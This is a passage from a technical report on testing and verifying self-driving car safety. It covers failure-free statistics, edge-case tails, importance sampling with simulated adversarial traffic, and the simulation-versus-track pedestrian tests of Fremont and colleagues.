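The difficulty is finding a value for $L$. An engineer can calculate one for a simple piece of physics, such as how the stopping distance changes with speed. But a driving program also makes decisions, and a tiny change in its inputs can switch it from braking to not braking. The margin then jumps, and no finite $L$ can bound a jump. Estimating $L$ from the tests is circular, because it assumes that the margin never changes more steeply between tested points than the steepest slope found so far. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, driving programs passed a test and then failed an easier one, which is a reason to doubt that their margins change gradually.

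Many search algorithms, like the ACAS X tree search, are proven to converge only if given unlimited runs. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (Malherbe and Vayatis, 2017) gives conditions for convergence when the function has some finite $L$. Unless $L$ is known, such a proof gives no point at which the tester can stop and conclude that the space contains no failures. Random sampling also converges, but in the braking example it takes 29 million years. I consider convergence a minimum requirement for a search algorithm, but it provides no evidence about the system under test.

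### Proof, and what theory rules out

If a model has a finite number of states, a program can visit every reachable one. If it finds no failure, the model has none. This is the strongest guarantee available, but it requires a model that is small enough to search completely and that matches the real system. The comparison of the ACAS X table with its safety theorem covered 649 billion points this way. If each of the ten braking parameters could take only 20 values, about $10^{13}$ runs would cover every combination. But ten 32-bit numbers allow about $10^{96}$ combinations, so practical methods have to reason about sets of states at once.

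People often cite theorems to argue that safety proofs for software are impossible. Those theorems are narrower than they sound.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Sifakis makes the same point about neural networks, which are so opaque that testing is the only way to examine them. The remark is true whenever the tests cover only some of the possible inputs. But if a program has only a few hundred possible inputs and always responds the same way to each, a tester can show that no bug remains by trying them all.

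Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So nobody can write a tool that decides, for every possible braking program, whether it ever fails to brake. The theorem does not rule out a proof about one particular program, or a tool that sometimes answers "unknown". It also assumes unlimited memory, which no car has.

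Cars and aircraft are hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches such as the start of braking. In the 1990s Thomas Henzinger and colleagues showed that no algorithm can decide, for every hybrid system, whether it can reach an unsafe state. This holds even for some quite simple kinds of hybrid system. They also identified restricted classes for which an algorithm exists. The ACAS X proofs are about particular hybrid models rather than hybrid systems in general.

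The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) represents a system's input, its output and the safety policy as one string $x$. It proves that for any fixed, sound proof system there is a threshold for $n$ above which the proof system cannot prove the statement "$x$ complies with the policy and the complexity of $x$ is greater than $n$" for any $x$. If it could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one of such a statement, then print the $x$ in it. For large enough $n$, that program would be shorter than $n$, contradicting the proven claim that the complexity of $x$ is greater than $n$.

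The theorem is sound, but it does not support Hasan's stronger conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. The obstacle in the proof is proving that a case is complex, which a verifier does not need to do. A camera image full of random specks may take millions of symbols to describe, but confirming that "brake" obeys the rule "brake when the gap is under 20 metres" takes one comparison. An ordinary proof system can certify every compliant case for any policy that a computer can check case by case. The theorem also concerns single decisions, whereas a tester wants to know about all scenarios together.

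None of these results forbids a proof for a particular bounded model, and a simple one takes two lines. A car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed $v$, its brakes respond after at most $\tau$ seconds, and it then slows by at least $b$ metres per second every second. From the moment of the brake command it travels at most

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

If the system gives the command while the gap is at least this distance plus 1 metre, the car stops at least 1 metre short. At 50 km/h, with a half-second delay and $b = 8$, the command must come no later than 20 metres from the obstacle. The inequality covers every speed, which no number of simulated runs can do. But the guarantee holds only if the system gives the command, and the invented fault is a filter that prevents it. A proof that the car will stop in time would therefore have to cover the filter too.

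*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) lists three reservations about proofs of software correctness. First, people and proof-producing programs make mistakes, and if a proof is wrong, the failure rate is unknown. Second, automated tools can handle only programs of limited size and complexity. Third, the formal specification may not express what the engineers wanted, in which case software that meets it can still fail.

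### What failure-free running can prove

Even when testers cannot prove that a system never fails, the formula for random testing can give an upper limit on how often it fails. After $n$ random runs without a failure, they can have 95% confidence that the probability of failure per run is below $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that if the true probability were higher than $3/n$, $n$ runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

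The rule applies only if the tester draws the runs independently, in the proportions the system will encounter in use, and the system stays the same throughout. Adversarial runs do not meet these conditions, because each depends on the results of earlier ones and the algorithm selects them for danger. A thousand adversarial runs without a failure may be better evidence than a thousand random ones, but testers cannot use this rule to derive a failure rate from them. This report covers methods that correct for the selection in its discussion of simulated traffic.

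For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Littlewood gives the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system, which must act only when something goes wrong. Showing that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and showing at most once in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, after it had received its licence. The tests used for the licence were intensive but did not represent the demands the reactor would make in operation, so they supported no direct claim about reliability. Experts weighed them with other evidence and settled on one failure in 1,000 demands, although the original requirement was one in 10,000.

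Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, take a system that may fail in one of every $10^9$ ten-hour missions. Its average time to failure is then about $10^{10}$ hours. They calculate how long engineers should expect to wait for a single failure:

| Copies under test | Expected time to one failure |
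|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These are average waiting times for one failure, and one failure is too little data to estimate the failure rate reliably. By the rule of three, testing would have to run about three times as long without a failure to establish the same rate as a 95% upper bound.

Fixing faults along the way and extrapolating the improvement does not make the method workable, because testing finds the common faults first and each later repair improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli use data from an experiment in which the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would need to remove 23 faults to reach the required level, and the 23rd alone would take an expected 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood reports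 a similar pattern in data on large IBM systems, where about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear about once in 5,000 years of running.

Faster testing could, in principle, shorten the time required. Butler and Finelli show that a system with one input per day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to test. They saw little hope in this for flight control, which handles ten or more inputs per second. But at today's scale of simulation, a million simulators running in real time could complete $10^{10}$ hours in about 14 months. Those hours count only if the simulated conditions occur as often as the real ones and the simulated system fails when the real one would, so the main difficulty becomes validating the simulation rather than finding enough computing power.

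Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that self-driving cars would have to cover hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles on real roads to demonstrate their reliability. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, it would take 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which matches the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

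The death rate for human driving in the United States is now almost the same. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. The agency's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects 0.99 for the first three months of 2026. At that rate the requirement rises to about 303 million miles, because it takes more miles to show that a system matches a lower death rate.

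Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (December 2026) that Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles autonomously. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving one of its cars, 200 million miles would show only that the death rate is below 1.5 per 100 million miles. The podcast episode *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026) adds that the software keeps changing and that a good record does not prove safety on a much larger scale or in new cities. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so comparisons of injury rates need fewer miles.

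### Surprises that nobody made variable

So far the failure has been inside the ten-parameter space, but a search can also miss failures outside it, because it varies only what someone made variable. This is why the pedestrian test could never include a pedestrian who turns back halfway. Suppose the braking system also fails whenever the car in front is towing a boat, because the radar reflects off the boat in an unusual way. Since no parameter describes a trailer, the tester could run all $10^{13}$ cells without seeing this failure, even if it might happen every few minutes near the coast on a summer weekend.

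Adding an eleventh parameter is easy once somebody has thought of it. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives examples of what people overlook. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Other surprises combine ordinary things, such as a person and a stop sign. Someone resting a hand on a stop sign fixed in the ground may be a pedestrian about to cross, but someone holding one on a loose pole is a construction worker, and the car must stay stopped until the worker turns the sign.

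Koopman's main argument, in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), is that how much testing improves safety depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. He supposes that a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average, and that its developers test it for a billion miles and fix whatever they find. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, every kind appears about ten times, and with luck the developers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the same testing reveals only about 1% of them. After the developers fix those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles on average.

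A distribution like the one with 100,000 kinds has a heavy tail, meaning that each event is very unlikely but there are so many that together they matter. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a heavy tail could make a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing impossible. Koopman's figures are illustrative, and data would be needed to show whether real roads are like this.

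The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, could help to answer this question. It gives the probability that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before. It is calculated by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. In Koopman's example, the developers observe about 1,000 surprises either way. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost none appears only once, so the estimate is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 appear only once, so the estimate is 99%. Developers who keep seeing new problems and few repeats should conclude that most of the danger is still undiscovered.

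The estimate requires independent observations made under unchanging conditions, so it cannot be used on the results of an adversarial search. It also depends on how finely people sort failures into kinds, and it does not measure how serious the undiscovered failures are. If the tests have produced no failures, the estimate is zero, which would be quite misleading in the braking example, so the rule of three is safer there.

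### Coverage, and a more limited claim

In the October 2026 interview with Xiao, Sifakis's objection to the claim of 10 to 11 billion accident-free simulated miles is mainly about conditions like these. At an average of 30 miles per hour, 10 billion miles take about 330 million hours. By the rule of three, that many accident-free hours would support an accident rate below one in a hundred million hours, the level he demands for safety-critical tasks. So the number of miles is large enough, and the dispute is over whether they are representative.

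He told Xiao that without a standard of coverage there is no scientific basis for claiming that a robotaxi is safe, and his article explains why driving has no such standard. Tests have to cover every fixed road layout, such as roundabouts, motorway entrances and junctions with stop signs, and the movements of everything around the car in each one. Testing only the hardest cases does not solve this problem, given the inconsistency that Li and colleagues found.

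Sifakis contrasts this with conventional software, where testers can check that they have run every line of code or every logical branch. I think this contrast makes conventional software testing look slightly better than it is. The faulty radar filter runs in every braking scenario, so a handful of tests would cover all its lines without revealing the fault. Code coverage shows that the tests ran each part of a program, but not whether they ran it with the values that make it fail.

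Since June 2026 he has been chief scientific adviser to the AI innovation centre of Caocao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to have 100,000 robotaxis by 2030. His objection applies to Caocao's cars as much as to its American competitors', though he prefers China's approach of state rules and compliance tests to the American reliance on companies' own statistics. He recommends verifying about 15 driving manoeuvres separately and then verifying their combinations, which he admits is harder. Fifteen manoeuvres can form 759,375 different sequences of five.

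Engineers have partial measures of coverage. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) lists three used for autonomous vehicles: scenario coverage, situation coverage and requirements coverage. Situation coverage concerns conditions outside and inside the vehicle, while requirements coverage starts from the criteria the vehicle must meet. These measures help testers choose inputs and decide when to stop. Li and Wang (2023), in *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, want criteria showing that the simulation covers a large fraction of the relevant real situations. They also use a monitoring program to check each run for traffic violations and other potentially dangerous behaviour, because a test that records only crashes misses much of what went wrong.

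Tests can score highly on a coverage measure and still be likely to miss a fault. Suppose the braking tester gives each parameter 20 values and wants every pair of values from different parameters to occur together in at least one run. About 500 runs are enough. They would reliably expose a fault that depends on only two parameters, such as one triggered by heavy rain and hot brakes together. But the invented fault depends on all ten parameters, so the 500 runs would have about a one in 20 billion chance of triggering it.

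Coverage can still support a limited claim, for example that the system has no failures that depend on only two of the ten parameters, at the spacing and in the simulator tested. A developer can restrict the system to the conditions covered, such as dry motorways in daylight, and watch for anything else once it is in use. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) outline such an argument in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. The developer monitors the fleet aggressively, reports unusual situations and responds to near misses before a similar event causes a loss. The developer can then argue that the probability of a loss from an unhandled surprise is low enough, without claiming to know every possible surprise.

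How well this works depends on how many rare kinds of surprise there are. Suppose that one dangerous surprise in a hundred kills someone, and that the developers permanently fix each kind the first time it appears. With Koopman's 100 kinds, the surprises would kill about one person before every kind was fixed. With 100,000 kinds, hardly any surprise would recur, so the fixes would have almost no effect for billions of miles. The cars would keep killing about one person per 100 million miles, close to the present rate for human drivers.

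Fixes can also fail. Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He accepts that nobody will catch every edge case and asks whether developers can catch enough that people will accept the remaining risk. Based on the news about robotaxis, he thinks the industry has not reached that point and could easily need another decade. In the meantime, companies rely on remote staff to help cars in situations they cannot handle, which works only if the car detects that it needs help and the helper has time to understand the scene.

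Koopman and colleagues identify another weakness in the monitoring argument, which is that many cars may meet the same surprise at once. A power cut can switch off the traffic lights across a city and leave a whole fleet facing the same unfamiliar situation within minutes, before anyone can learn from what happened to the first car.

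## Simulated traffic trained to cause crashes

The rule of three cannot turn adversarial runs into a failure rate, because it applies only when conditions occur as often in the test as in use. Testers can still calculate a rate if they know how much rarer each run would be in ordinary traffic. A group at the University of Michigan led by Henry Liu built simulated traffic on this principle. Nearly all of its drivers behave normally, but at rare critical moments one of them makes a dangerous move near the test car. The test car crashes thousands of times more often than it otherwise would, and the group uses those crashes to calculate the car's crash rate in ordinary traffic.

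### Importance sampling

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the dangerous traffic. Let $F(x)$ be 1 if the run ends in a failure and 0 if it does not. Then

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x p(x)\,F(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,F(x).$$

The sum on the right is the average of $\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}F(x)$ over runs drawn from $q$. The tester can therefore simulate $n$ runs in the dangerous traffic and estimate

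$$P_{\text{fail}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,F(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

If the dangerous traffic makes a crash 10,000 times more common, that crash has a weight of 1/10,000.

Suppose a car crashes once in a million ordinary drives. After $n$ ordinary runs, the estimate of the crash probability $P$ has a relative error of about $\sqrt{(1-P)/(nP)}$. Reducing the error to 10% takes about $10^8$ runs, which contain about 100 crashes. Now suppose the car crashes in 1% of the dangerous runs and every crash has a weight of $10^{-4}$. The estimate is still $0.01 \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-6}$, but by the same formula with $P = 0.01$, a 10% error requires only 9,900 runs. At 30 seconds per run on one machine, the ordinary test takes 95 years and the dangerous one three and a half days. Real weights vary from crash to crash, which raises the number of runs needed.

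The method underestimates the crash probability if the dangerous traffic leaves out a kind of failure that ordinary traffic contains. Suppose the true crash probability is $3 \times 10^{-6}$, of which $1 \times 10^{-6}$ comes from other cars cutting in and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ from cars ahead braking hard. If the tester makes cutting in common but never includes hard braking, 9,900 runs give an estimate of $10^{-6}$ with an apparent error of 10%. A million runs shrink the apparent error to 1%, but the estimate is still a third of the true value, and the tester cannot detect the mistake from the results.

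One safeguard is to keep half of the runs ordinary. Braking crashes can then occur, each with a weight of 2, and the estimate becomes unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true value. But the estimate from a single test is still misleading nearly every time, because 9,900 runs have only about a 1% chance of containing a braking crash. About 99% of tests therefore give an estimate as low as before. In the rest, it jumps to about $2 \times 10^{-4}$, some 70 times too high.

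A perfect $q$ would contain only failures, each in proportion to its ordinary probability. Every weight would then equal $P_{\text{fail}}$, and a single run would give the exact answer. Building it would require knowing all the failures in advance, so practical methods approximate it. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) does this for a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft. Each test sets the aircraft's glide angle and distance from the runway, and records whether the network misses the runway in a simulated image. A statistical model fitted to the results predicts where the misses lie. The algorithm then tests points where the model's predictions are uncertain, points on the predicted boundary between hits and misses, and points inside the predicted failure region that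 are likely to occur in ordinary operation. The developers used the results to supplement the FAA's certification of the aircraft's machine-learning components.

Two numbers describe each of those runway tests, but a short drive in traffic involves many more. If eight neighbouring cars each make one decision per second, they make 104 decisions in 13 seconds, and the run's weight is the product of 104 ratios, one per decision. If each decision is 10% more likely in the dangerous traffic than in ordinary traffic, the weight is about 1/20,000. If each is 10% less likely, the weight is about 57,000. A few runs with very large weights then dominate the average, making the estimate useless.

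### One attacker at a time

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoided this problem by changing very few driving decisions. Most crashes involve only one or two vehicles for a short time, so the researchers altered the behaviour of at most one car at a time.

The simulation's ordinary traffic is based on everyday driving recorded by two University of Michigan programmes. In one, 108 drivers used sixteen instrumented Honda Accords over more than 40 days. Feng and colleagues kept only motorway driving at 20 to 40 metres per second on dry roads in daylight, which left 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes. They counted how often drivers made each manoeuvre in each situation. Every second, each simulated car makes one of 33 manoeuvres, chosen at random according to the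 recorded frequencies for its situation. The options are a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of braking and acceleration.

To decide when a car should attack, the program multiplies two numbers for each manoeuvre open to it. One is the manoeuvre's ordinary probability, and the other is the estimated probability that it leads to a crash with the test car. The product is the manoeuvre's criticality. The car with the highest total becomes the attacker for that second. It then follows its ordinary probabilities with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise picks a manoeuvre in proportion to criticality. This table shows an invented attacker with three options and $\varepsilon = 0.5$:

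| Manoeuvre | Ordinary probability | Chance of a crash | Probability in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.989 | 0 | 0.495 | 2.0 |
| Brake hard | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.20 |
| Cut in | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.455 | 0.0022 |

The attacker cuts in 455 times as often as an ordinary driver would, so a crash that follows gets correspondingly less weight in the estimate. Because $\varepsilon$ is above zero, every manoeuvre that ordinary drivers make can still occur, so the estimate is unbiased for the simulated traffic.

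The tester cannot look inside the test car's driving program, so the crash probabilities are calculated using a stand-in for it. Feng and colleagues used two standard traffic engineering models, one for following the car ahead and one for changing lanes. A poor stand-in slows the test because the attacks are less well aimed, but it does not bias the estimate.

The tests used two simulated self-driving cars, driving stretches of 400 metres. The first car used the same kinds of model as the stand-in, and the second was controlled by a program trained by reinforcement learning. Testing continued until the 90% confidence interval was within 30% of the estimated crash rate on either side, which takes about 30 crashes in ordinary traffic. The first car needed 44 million runs in ordinary traffic or 87,000 with attacks, a speed-up of about 500. The second needed 141 million or 23,000, a speed-up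 of about 6,000, so a close match between car and stand-in was not essential. The attacks changed fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres of nearby cars. In the altered traffic, the second car crashed in 4.6% of runs, which after weighting meant one crash per 1.54 million miles. Human drivers on American motorways average one per 479,000 miles.

### Training the attacker

The 2021 method relied on a hand-written rule for how often the attacker strikes. Two years later the group trained a neural network to set that probability at each critical moment. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, gave the network this reward after each training run:

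$$r(x) = -F(x)\;\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\;\frac{p(x)}{q_b(x)},$$

where $q$ is the traffic that the network would produce and $q_b$ is the traffic used to collect the training runs. A run without a crash earns zero. A crash earns a penalty, which is larger if the network's traffic makes that crash too rare. Reducing the average penalty reduces the variance of the final estimate, so the test needs fewer runs.

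Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because nearly every moment of driving is harmless and the network learns nothing from it. The group therefore kept only the moments when a manoeuvre by another car could noticeably change the chance of a crash, and joined them together. This removed 99.78% of the time steps on a two-lane motorway. In a related task, where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, it succeeded when trained on these moments alone but made no progress when trained on all the data.

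The best possible reward is zero, so a network that learns from its own traffic can improve its score by no longer producing the crashes that carry large weights. In an experiment that trained a network this way, the final estimate of the crash rate was too low, the same error as in the example of the braking cars. Feng and colleagues avoided this error by collecting all training runs in separate traffic, where the attacker strikes with a fixed probability of 1% at critical moments.

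They also put a real car through the test. A Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving program Autoware drove on a 4-kilometre motorway loop at the American Center for Mobility in Michigan and on the streets of Mcity, the university's test track. The other cars existed only in a simulator, which followed the Lincoln's movements and sent it their positions by radio. The real car braked and steered around virtual attackers, and nobody was in danger of being hit. The table gives the number of tests needed for the same 30% precision as before:

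| Test | Ordinary traffic | Traffic with trained attacker | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, Mcity | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

This is the basis of the stated speed-up of $10^3$ to $10^5$. The figures include only test runs, not training runs. However, the group reused one trained network on a second simulated car and still tested that car about a thousand times faster.

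The evidence is strongest for the simulated motorway, where the group ran the tests in full both with and without the attacker. In 234 million ordinary runs, the car crashed at a rate of $1.58 \times 10^{-7}$ per run. With the attacker, it crashed about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash matched the ordinary ones within the precision of the test.

The speed-ups on the tracks need more caution. Nobody can drive a real car through 25 million tests, so there was no direct measurement to compare with the estimate from 156. Even the number of laps the simulations suggested was too many for a university group, so Feng and colleagues replaced the traffic based on recorded driving with a simpler version that added randomness to the two traffic-engineering models. The estimated crash rate is therefore for a real car in this simplified traffic. Because the Lincoln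 received the other cars' positions by radio, the test could not show whether it would fail to detect them.

### How far the real rate can differ

Importance sampling recovers the crash rate in the simulated ordinary traffic, which may differ from the rate on the road. Feng and colleagues argue that results from this traffic can represent a car's safety in the real world because all the traffic's behaviour comes from recorded driving, but the mathematics does not show that the two rates match.

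The total variation distance gives a limit on this difference. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$D = \sup_{A}\,\bigl|P_{\text{real}}(A) - P_{\text{sim}}(A)\bigr|,$$

where $A$ ranges over everything that can happen in a drive. A crash is one of those events, so

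$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{crash}) \le P_{\text{sim}}(\text{crash}) + D.$$

Suppose the simulator is perfect except that one real drive in 1,000 includes an event it does not simulate, such as a mattress falling off a lorry. Then $D = 0.001$. If the simulated crash probability is $10^{-8}$ and the car crashes in every such event, the real probability is about 0.001, or 100,000 times higher. The car will probably cope with most of these events, but even if it crashes in only one in 1,000 of them, the real probability is still about 100 times the simulated one. Running more simulations cannot reduce this difference.

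Even a good simulator can have a $D$ of 0.001. Small errors add up over a drive, so if the probabilities for each second are off by at most 0.0001, $D$ can reach 0.001 after ten seconds. Measuring $D$ precisely enough is no easier than measuring the real crash rate, because showing that $D$ is below $10^{-8}$ would also establish the real crash rate to within $10^{-8}$.

The Michigan traffic has several gaps of this kind. Its hardest braking is 4 metres per second squared, about half of what a car can manage on a dry road. A simulated car ahead therefore needs at least 112 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, when a real one might stop in 56. A dangerous type of lane change that made up one in 100,000 would most likely be missing from the 14,000 recorded, and a manoeuvre that was never recorded never occurs in the simulation, with or without an attacker. In the 2021 traffic, every lane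 change also takes one second and all drivers choose independently. Feng and colleagues checked that traffic over about 20,000 simulated kilometres by comparing speeds and distances between cars with the recordings. The match was close, but 20,000 kilometres of ordinary driving contain very little of the behaviour that precedes a crash.

The simplified traffic on the test tracks is further from reality. It is based on two models of a type that reproduces overall traffic patterns well but differences between individual drivers poorly, according to a survey by Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*.

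Statistical guarantees from simulation also depend on how closely the simulator matches the real system. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, derive upper limits on a robot's failure probability from a finite number of runs, however complicated the robot is. These limits assume that the simulator represents the real system exactly. The paper also gives looser limits that allow for a mismatch, but the engineer has to specify its size. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which compared simulated drives with drives on a track, concluded that its simulator was not yet accurate enough for simulation alone to support guarantees about the real car.

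### Danger against realism

Much recent research on simulated traffic aims only to produce dangerous scenarios, not to estimate a crash rate. A recurring difficulty is that the most effective attacks are often ones no driver would make. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) reports that a generator trained only for danger often loses its realism, and proposes letting the tester adjust the balance between the two after training. *SaFeR* (2026) describes the opposite problem in generators trained to imitate recorded traffic, which produce too few dangerous events because the recordings contain so few. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) reports that strict realism requirements can also weaken the attacks.

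Importance sampling partly removes the conflict. A far-fetched attack wastes computing time but barely affects the estimate, because its weight is close to zero. A realism limit can do more damage, because if it forbids an attack that real drivers occasionally make, the estimate leaves out the resulting crashes. If a generator doesn't assign weights, someone has to judge separately whether its crashes are plausible.

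Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* that recorded traffic often offers few opportunities to cause a crash. In 20% of the recordings in a large Waymo dataset, the recording car never moves, and 30% begin with no other road user within 10 metres. They trained a generator to add one vehicle to a starting scene, choosing its position, speed and destination. A simulator then plays out the next nine seconds. The generator receives the highest reward if the test car causes a collision, and smaller rewards for near misses.

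Several rules keep the scenes plausible. The generator loses reward if the added vehicle begins off the road, overlaps another vehicle or collides with the test car within the first second. It also loses reward as its output drifts from that of a version trained only on real scenes. In tests with 12 combinations of driving programs, the method substantially increased the number of collisions that counted as the test car's fault.

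"Fault" here means the front of the test car hit something while moving faster than half a metre per second. By that definition, a car is also at fault if it runs into someone who has just cut in recklessly. One second is also a short warning, since a car at 50 km/h needs about 1.7 seconds of hard braking to stop. Some of the added collisions may therefore be ones that no driver could have prevented by braking. The drift penalty keeps the added vehicle statistically similar to recorded ones, but it does not show how often such a scene would occur on a road.

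An experiment on simulated Hong Kong streets appears to contradict the trade-off. In *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*, Li, Deng and Sun (2026) chose four areas with many accidents and used a tree search, like the one in the ACAS X tests, to steer one vehicle into a collision. When the search rewarded only collisions, 75.6% of runs ended in one. When it also penalised harsh acceleration, sharp turns and other unnatural driving, the figure rose to 85%. With these penalties, the steered vehicle relied mostly on hard braking instead of using all kinds of dangerous manoeuvre about equally.

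Hard braking is a believable cause of a crash, so the change is an improvement. But the penalties measure comfort, physical feasibility and closeness to a collision, and none of them compares the vehicle with recorded drivers. The experiment shows that smoother attacks can succeed more often, but not that people drive that way. When the vehicle followed the simulator's ordinary driver model, there were no collisions. Feng and colleagues had rejected the standard models in the same simulator because those models were built never to crash. If the model of ordinary traffic gives every crash a probability of zero, every crash that a search finds has a weight of zero, and the estimated crash rate is zero however badly the test car drives.

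## A pedestrian crossing, in simulation and on a test track

Testers who cannot measure the total variation distance between a simulator and the road can run the same few tests in both and compare the results. Daniel Fremont and colleagues did this in 2020 with a self-driving car and a dummy pedestrian. Their paper, *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, reports few enough runs for a reader to examine each one.

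### From 1,294 simulations to seven track tests

In the test, the car turns right at a junction and meets a pedestrian who starts to cross, hesitates and then walks on. The team wrote this scenario in Scenic, a programming language in which a short program can describe many situations and how probable each one is. Three disturbances varied: the delay between the car moving off and the pedestrian starting to walk (7 to 15 seconds), the distance the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and the length of the hesitation. The walking speed stayed at 1 metre per second.

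The team used LGSVL, a simulator from LG Electronics. They drove around GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, with laser scanners and cameras, and turned the data into a simulated copy of the site, down to the cracks in the road. They tested Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving program from the Chinese company Baidu. It drove both the simulated car and a real Lincoln MKZ.

The safety requirement was for the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart, and the safety margin was the smallest distance between them during the run minus 2.5 metres. The car's centre is 2.1 metres from its front bumper and 0.95 metres from its side. At the limit, the centre of a pedestrian directly in front of the car is therefore 0.4 metres from the bumper, while the centre of one directly beside it is 1.55 metres from the car's side.

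The testing toolkit VerifAI drew values from the Scenic program and ran 1,294 simulations, of which 2% broke the requirement. Most of these failures formed one cluster. The team left out others, in which the pedestrian set off late, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them. It chose seven cases for the track: two failures (F1 and F2), three marginal cases that passed but lay close to failures (M1 to M3), and two safe cases surrounded by other safe ones (S1 and S2).

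On the track, a motor and pulley pulled the dummy across the road on a low platform. The team wanted the dummy to start when the car came within a set distance. The equipment did not support this, so someone started a countdown when the car moved off and released the dummy by hand when the countdown ended. Eight people needed half a day to set up the test and another half-day for about 25 runs. The table covers the 23 runs reported in the paper.

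| Case | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distances on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

In the first run of F1, the car braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy stood in the road, and finally hit it.

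### What 23 runs can establish

The paper reports that 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and that 93.3% of the safe cases were also safe there. These are percentages of runs, not cases. Five of the eight runs of F1 and F2 were unsafe, and 14 of the 15 runs of the other five cases were safe.

With so few runs, both figures could be far from the true rates. The standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 91% for the first. For the second, the true share of unsafe runs could be anywhere from 0.2% to 32%. The upper limit is the value of $p$ that solves

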